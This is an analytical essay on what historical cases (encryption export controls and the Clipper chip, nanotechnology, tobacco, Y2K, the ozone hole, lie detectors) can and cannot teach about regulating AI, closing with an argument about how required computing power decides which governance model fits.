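### Why the encryption controls failed

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until the 1970s it was mostly a government matter. Academics then invented public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate securely without first meeting to exchange a secret key. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, feared it could no longer read them.

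The NSA first tried to stop the National Science Foundation from funding cryptography research. When an engineering society was told that a cryptography conference would break arms-export rules, newspapers accused the agency of harassing scientists, and Congress held hearings. In 1979 the NSA began discussing the problem openly with academics. The two sides agreed that some national security review was legitimate but should have limits. Vermeer attributes the policy's early success to this agreement.

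The US government classed strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export, but the restriction did not last, because banks, shops and hospitals came to need encryption. The strength of encryption depends on the length of its key. A key of n binary digits, or bits, has 2ⁿ possible values, so a 40-bit key has about a trillion values to try. A 128-bit key has about 3 × 10²⁶ times as many. In the 1990s the software company Netscape offered Americans a browser with 128-bit keys and most foreigners one with 40-bit keys. In 1995 a researcher in France broke a message from the foreign version in eight days.

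Companies could export stronger encryption if they accepted key escrow, in which someone kept a spare key for the authorities. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt phone calls, with two federal agencies each holding half of the spare key. Hardly anybody bought the chip, and foreign customers had little reason to buy a product that the American government could unlock. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could keep the chip's encryption and disable the government's access.

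The export controls on encryption failed partly because encryption is mathematics and software, which people can copy or write for themselves. One publisher printed the code of a popular encryption program as a book, since the rules did not cover print. American companies also complained that they were losing sales to foreign competitors. In 1996 a committee of the National Research Council concluded that the advantages of wider use of encryption outweighed the disadvantages. Court cases on free speech weakened the controls further, and the government removed most of them within a few years.

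Vermeer thinks the policy very likely slowed the worldwide spread of strong encryption, although the determined users who most worried the NSA could still get it. It also made honest people less safe. Developers had built the weak export version into common standards, and in 2015 researchers found that attackers could trick many browsers and websites into using it. In 2023 other researchers found deliberately weakened encryption in a radio system that emergency services use.

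Encryption therefore complicates the lesson that Bommasani and colleagues take from the internet, because if early choices last, so do regulators' early mistakes. If the Clipper chip had become standard, devices might still have its flaw.

### What early attention did for nanotechnology

Governments can also prepare for a technology without restricting it. Around 2000, governments were investing heavily in nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules. Some people feared its dangers, from toxic particles to tiny self-copying machines that would turn the planet into "gray goo". Officials had seen the public turn against genetically modified crops and wanted to avoid the same reaction to nanotechnology.

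The American government's National Nanotechnology Initiative brought researchers, companies, campaigners and teachers together to discuss the technology's risks and benefits. A 2003 law made broad participation part of the programme, and the federal government funded research on health, the environment and society. In an article for The Conversation, two scholars of innovation argue that this approach laid the foundation for the technology to thrive, and that AI policy has relied too heavily on company executives and technical experts.

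One of them, Andrew Maynard, helped to lead the work, so he was judging a programme he took part in. The programme did produce safety standards and useful research. In 2008, for example, Maynard and other scientists reported that long carbon nanotubes harmed mice in a similar way to asbestos, which gave employers a specific hazard to guard against. Nanotechnology also avoided a backlash as large as the one against genetically modified crops, though this may be because most of its products were unexciting, such as coatings and computer parts. Nobody built the self-copying machines, so the programme never had to deal with the most extreme danger.

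### When to act before there is proof

Tobacco is often cited as a reason to act before there is proof, and the best support for that argument comes from the decade before 1964. A clear warning in 1954 would have done little harm, and the government could have withdrawn it if the early studies had been wrong. By 1964 American officials had strong proof and still settled for a feeble warning, so their failure that year was not a case of waiting for proof. The encryption controls did harm while they were in force and left weaknesses behind after the government dropped them. The harm a rule would do if the fear proved mistaken, and whether anyone could undo it, therefore matter as much as the strength of the evidence.

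How a product is made and distributed also affects whether a government can control it. Cigarettes come from factories, and a government that requires a new label can check the packs. Encryption software spread through copying, and people abroad could write their own. Honest companies obeyed the export rules, but determined users got around them.

The restrictions also differ in whether they harm ordinary users. A warning on a cigarette packet doesn't make smoking more dangerous, but weaker encryption exposed people to criminals as well as to the police. Requiring AI developers to leave a way in for the authorities could have the same effect, because criminals might find it too.

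The tobacco and encryption cases also suggest different answers about whether companies should help write the rules. Gilmore and colleagues would exclude from policymaking any company whose profits a policy could affect, whatever it sells, and consult it only where necessary, for example on how to carry out the policy. Vermeer blames the failure of encryption policy partly on the exclusion of private companies. Health officials did not need the tobacco industry's advice because they wanted people to stop buying its product. Governments want people to use AI, and they need developers' technical knowledge to regulate it. But governments can ask companies for facts without letting them decide how strict the rules should be.

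AI falls on both sides of these distinctions. Compulsory testing, disclosure and accident reports are more like a warning label, because they mainly burden the developer and a government can relax them if the danger proves small. When a company runs a model on its own computers, officials also know whom to order to change or withdraw it. Once a developer publishes the model file for anyone to download, an order to withdraw it would be about as ineffective as the ban on exporting encryption was.

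## How far can lessons from other technologies be trusted?

People can cite tobacco to argue that governments should regulate AI early, or encryption to argue that they should hold back. Morse (2025), in *Back to the future?*, notices something similar in proposals for international rules. People who worry about an arms race borrow from nuclear institutions, while those who worry about uncertainty prefer a scientific panel like the UN's on climate. A worry is a sensible place to start looking for ideas, but a precedent chosen because it matches a worry can't also be evidence that the worry is justified.

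There are also few cases to learn from. Governments have tried only once, in 1946, to put a new superweapon under international ownership, and we cannot know whether they would have succeeded if Stalin had been less suspicious. Hatz reports that some of the researchers she reviewed admit they cannot tell from a single case which of its many features decided the outcome.

Aidinoff and Kaiser complain in *We've Been Here Before* that commentators keep returning to the Manhattan Project and the 1975 Asilomar meeting. Vermeer chose nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering for his RAND study mainly because influential people were already proposing them as models for AI. That is a reasonable way to test popular comparisons, but it leaves out technologies that nobody influential has proposed.

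Hindsight makes the outcomes of these cases look more predictable than they were. The Internet Governance Project's *A Review of the Draft Report of the California Working Group* (2025) raises this objection to the advice that Bommasani and colleagues gave California's governor. According to the review, people who think regulators can foresee and prevent complicated problems by stepping in early are mistakenly projecting today's knowledge onto the past.

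The objection is strong against the internet case but weak against the tobacco case. In 1974, engineers would have had to guess that banks and hospitals would one day depend on their network, and which of its weaknesses criminals would exploit. But a chemist at a cigarette company wrote down the link between smoking and lung cancer in 1953. A lesson from history is more trustworthy if someone at the time reached the same conclusion from the available evidence.

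### Catastrophes that never came

Sceptics also argue from history. In CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, James Lewis lists past predictions of disaster that proved wrong. In 1964 the *New Republic* announced that the world had entered an age of famine, but obesity became widespread instead. In the early 1970s writers thought the Earth could not sustain 4 billion people, and it now has 8 billion. In 2019 a pundit predicted that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions in a short time, but Covid-19 killed 7 million in three years. Lewis also cites peak oil and the two-century-old fear that machines will abolish work.

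He makes one exception, nuclear war, because thousands of weapons existed and missiles could deliver them in under 40 minutes. He thinks people learned to imagine other dangers from this real one and the films about it. He warns that governments that turn such fears into law will hold back the economy and hurt poorer people most.

A long run of failed predictions is a good reason to ask for evidence before believing the next one. But some of Lewis's examples are weaker than they look. His figure of 7 million counts confirmed deaths, and the World Health Organization estimates that the pandemic caused about 15 million deaths in its first two years alone, despite lockdowns and vaccines. The pundit may have got the number wrong, but a pandemic did begin within about a year. Famine receded partly because governments and foundations that feared it paid plant breeders to develop more productive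 wheat and rice. A list of past predictions of human extinction can include only failed ones, because no one would survive to record a correct one.

In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter written for the European Environment Agency, Hansen and Tickner looked for false alarms among 88 cases that critics had described as needless regulation. They found only four, in which regulators had acted against a danger that strong evidence later showed did not exist. In one of these, the American government vaccinated over 40 million people in 1976 against a swine flu epidemic that never came, and the campaign led to some deaths. About a third of the 88 cases turned out to be real risks, such as acid rain, and scientists had not settled another third.

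The count is low partly because of how Hansen and Tickner defined a false alarm. They excluded alarms on which no government acted, which would rule out several of Lewis's examples. They also required scientists to be highly confident that there was no harm, which is hard to prove. They left mobile phones undecided, for instance, because studies had mostly covered less than ten years of use. Measuring how often warnings come true would require a list of warnings compiled before anyone knew the outcomes, and neither Lewis nor Hansen and Tickner had one.

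### The millennium bug and the ozone hole

If people act on a warning and prevent the disaster, the warning can look false afterwards. The best-known dispute of this sort is about the year 2000 computer bug, or Y2K. Many programs stored years as two digits and would read 2000 as 1900. People feared that power, banking and air traffic control would all fail at midnight on 31 December 1999. The United States spent an estimated $100 billion on preparations, and nothing very serious happened.

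*The Y2K scare* (Quiggin 2004) argues that most of the money spent on fixing the Y2K bug was wasted. Quiggin, an Australian economist, had doubted the danger in print beforehand. Italy's official committee on the bug first met in February 1999, yet Italy came through as well as the countries that had worked on the problem for years. So did many small businesses that had done little. Quiggin also cites a consultancy's estimate that 35% of failures would occur during 1999, when many organisations' computers already had to handle the 2000 financial year, and 65% from 1 January 2000 onwards. Since nobody reported the failure of a critical system in 1999, he reasons, the best forecast for 2000 was that none would fail then either.

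Thomas (2017) replies in *What Really Happened in Y2K?* that engineers found dangerous faults by testing for them. When a Swedish nuclear power station set its computers' clocks forward in 1998, the reactor shut down. When Chrysler did the same at a car factory, the security system stopped anyone from entering or leaving. Thomas led the consultancy Deloitte's international work on the bug, so he had a reputation to defend.

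His explanation for Italy is that late starters benefited from other people's work. Suppliers had already corrected much of the software, and the cost of repairing a line of code had fallen from a dollar or two to a few cents. He also quotes figures showing that Italy spent $2.5 billion in 1999, about half as much per telephone line as the United States. Italy had therefore prepared, though less than America, so it is a poor test of what would have happened if nobody had done anything.

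The Y2K faults were real, and some were missed. A hospital computer system in England miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 of them received wrong results from screening for Down's syndrome. The predictions of general collapse were much less sound. They relied heavily on the expected failure of chips built into lifts, pumps and other equipment. According to the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), experts had expected 2–3% of these chips to fail, but tests in late 1999 suggested that only 0.001% would.

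The senators still judged the spending justified, because the threat had looked real in 1998 and early 1999. It is fair to judge a decision by what people knew when they made it. But hardly anyone later checked which repairs had mattered. Quiggin notes in *Y2K* that there was almost no serious peer-reviewed research on how bad the problem was or whether a cheaper response would have worked.

Scientists studied the ozone layer far more thoroughly. In 1974 two chemists warned that gases used in refrigerators and spray cans could destroy ozone high in the atmosphere, where it blocks harmful ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments agreed in Montreal to cut production of the gases. The worst never happened here either, but few people call the warning a false alarm, because scientists measured the gases, the damage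 and then the start of the recovery.

*Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, from the UN's weather agency (WMO, 2025), reports that ozone-depleting substances over Antarctica have declined by about a third since their peak around 2000, relative to levels before the hole. If current policies continue, ozone there should return to its 1980 level around 2066. Scientists can also separate the effects of policy from chance. WMO attributes the modest ozone loss of 2024 partly to natural variation, but credits the long-term improvement to international action.

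It is therefore easier to tell an averted disaster from a false alarm if somebody measured the danger before anyone acted on it. Evidence from places that took fewer precautions also helps, as do any failures that happened despite the precautions. The ozone warning is convincing even though there is no unprotected atmosphere to compare with ours. For the millennium bug, the tests show that many repairs were necessary, while the chip figures and Italy's quiet New Year are evidence against the worst predictions.

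AI companies could gather the same kinds of evidence now. They could publish how often a model misbehaves with and without a particular safeguard, and report incidents in a common format so that outsiders can compare careful developers with careless ones. This would work for fraud and hacking, which happen often enough to measure, but it would help much less with loss of control, because one failure might leave nobody able to make the comparison.

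The incentives are different too. Quiggin points out that managers who overspent on the Y2K bug risked no blame, while those who did too little risked a lawsuit. He wants governments to appoint official sceptics, as the Catholic Church once appointed a devil's advocate to argue against proposed saints. An AI executive who delays a product loses sales immediately, so an AI company may need an appointed advocate for caution more than it needs a sceptic.

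### Comparing cases side by side

No single precedent is close enough to copy. *Analysis of key AI analogies*, a LessWrong forum post, concludes that nothing matches AI closely across the more than 50 characteristics that matter for governing it. Aidinoff and Kaiser recommend studying several cases together and paying as much attention to the differences as to the similarities. They discuss nuclear weapons and biotechnology, but also the lie detector, which people rarely mention in debates about AI.

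American judges began excluding lie-detector evidence in the 1920s because scientists did not generally accept the method. But the rule applied only in court, and employers still adopted the machine. In 1983 a government office estimated that organisations outside the federal government were giving over a million tests a year for employment decisions alone. Aidinoff and Kaiser see facial recognition following the same path. It has spread among police forces and private companies, although government tests found that most of the algorithms did far worse on some groups than on others. False matches were more than 100 times as common for West African men as for Eastern European men.

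People who study only the Manhattan Project and Asilomar could easily miss this problem, because it arises when a technology moves from a closely watched setting to one that nobody watches. Lie detectors do harm because they don't work, whereas people fear superintelligence because it might work extremely well. The history of lie detectors is therefore a better guide to AI's present harms than to loss of control.

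Aidinoff and Kaiser conclude that self-policing by experts is rarely enough, that people outside the research community should take part in oversight, and that reviews should be repeated as a technology changes. But they rely on only three cases, all of which favour more oversight. A fairer set would include a technology that caution held back for no good reason, such as food irradiation, one of four false alarms identified by Hansen and Tickner.

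### Matching the model to the technology

Vermeer asks which features of a technology made a way of governing it work, and whether AI shares them. He describes three situations.

| Situation | Closest model | What it would involve |
|---|---|---|
| AI could do serious harm, takes great resources and depends on physical parts that governments can monitor | Nuclear technology | An international agency that reduces risk and shares the benefits, so that countries need not build their own systems |
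| AI poses little danger | The internet | Private bodies that set standards, with governments funding research and protecting privacy |
| AI could do serious harm but is easy to build | Genetic engineering | Trusted scientific bodies that help developers agree on rules |

The nuclear model also depends on agreement that the danger is serious, and Vermeer doubts that vague or speculative risks can produce it. He treats encryption mainly as a warning against trying to control something that people can copy. He also says different kinds of AI could need different models at the same time.

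How far lessons from other technologies can be trusted for AI in late 2026 depends on how much computing power a dangerous model needs. It may be that only a company with an enormous data centre can build one. Or cheap open models, which anyone can download, may catch up with the leading models within months.

| Vermeer's question | Dangerous models need vast computing power | Cheap open models catch up within months |
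|---|---|---|
| Could it do serious harm? | Yes | Yes |
| Does it have military as well as civilian uses? | Yes | Yes |
| Does it take resources that few have? | Yes | Only for the first few months |
| Can governments control its physical parts? | Yes, the chips in large data centres | Hardly, since ordinary computers are enough |
| Do people agree on the danger? | Partly | Partly |
| **Closest model** | **Nuclear technology** | **Genetic engineering** |

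Three of the five answers are the same in both columns. The Hugging Face break-in and the export controls on Anthropic's models support the first two. Governments endorsed the Bletchley declaration, but President Trump later called the fear of catastrophe a hoax, so agreement is partial.

The recommendation depends on how much computing power a dangerous model needs. If it needs something like the 100,000 specialised chips used to train a leading model in 2025, inspectors can look for data centres of that size and governments can license them. If a much smaller cluster is enough, inspectors could count every chip in the large data centres and still miss the dangerous model.

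Neither precedent fits AI perfectly. Governments are unlikely to accept nuclear-style inspections without firmer agreement on the danger. The genetic engineering precedent has a more serious weakness, because biologists kept to their rules partly because colleagues and funders were watching, and neither group would be watching a criminal who has downloaded an AI model. If cheap AI models do catch up, governments would also have to spend more on defences, such as fixing software vulnerabilities before attackers find them.

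Both assumptions could also be true at different times. Suppose training a model with some dangerous ability takes 100,000 chips today, and better methods cut that number by two thirds every year. It would take about 33,000 chips after one year, 11,000 after two and 3,700 after three. Inspectors who can reliably find any data centre with 10,000 or more chips could enforce a limit for two years but not for three. Governments could use those two years to prepare for when inspections no longer work, unless somebody stole or published the model file first.

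Some of the disagreement over precedents is therefore about how many chips dangerous AI will require. One person may want an atomic energy agency for AI and another may warn of a second Clipper chip, even though they agree about what happened in 1946 and 1993. They disagree about how quickly dangerous abilities will become cheap to develop. Researchers can measure this by testing how long open models take to match the leading closed ones, and how many chips they need to do it. Lewis would still disagree with both people, because he doesn't think the danger is real.
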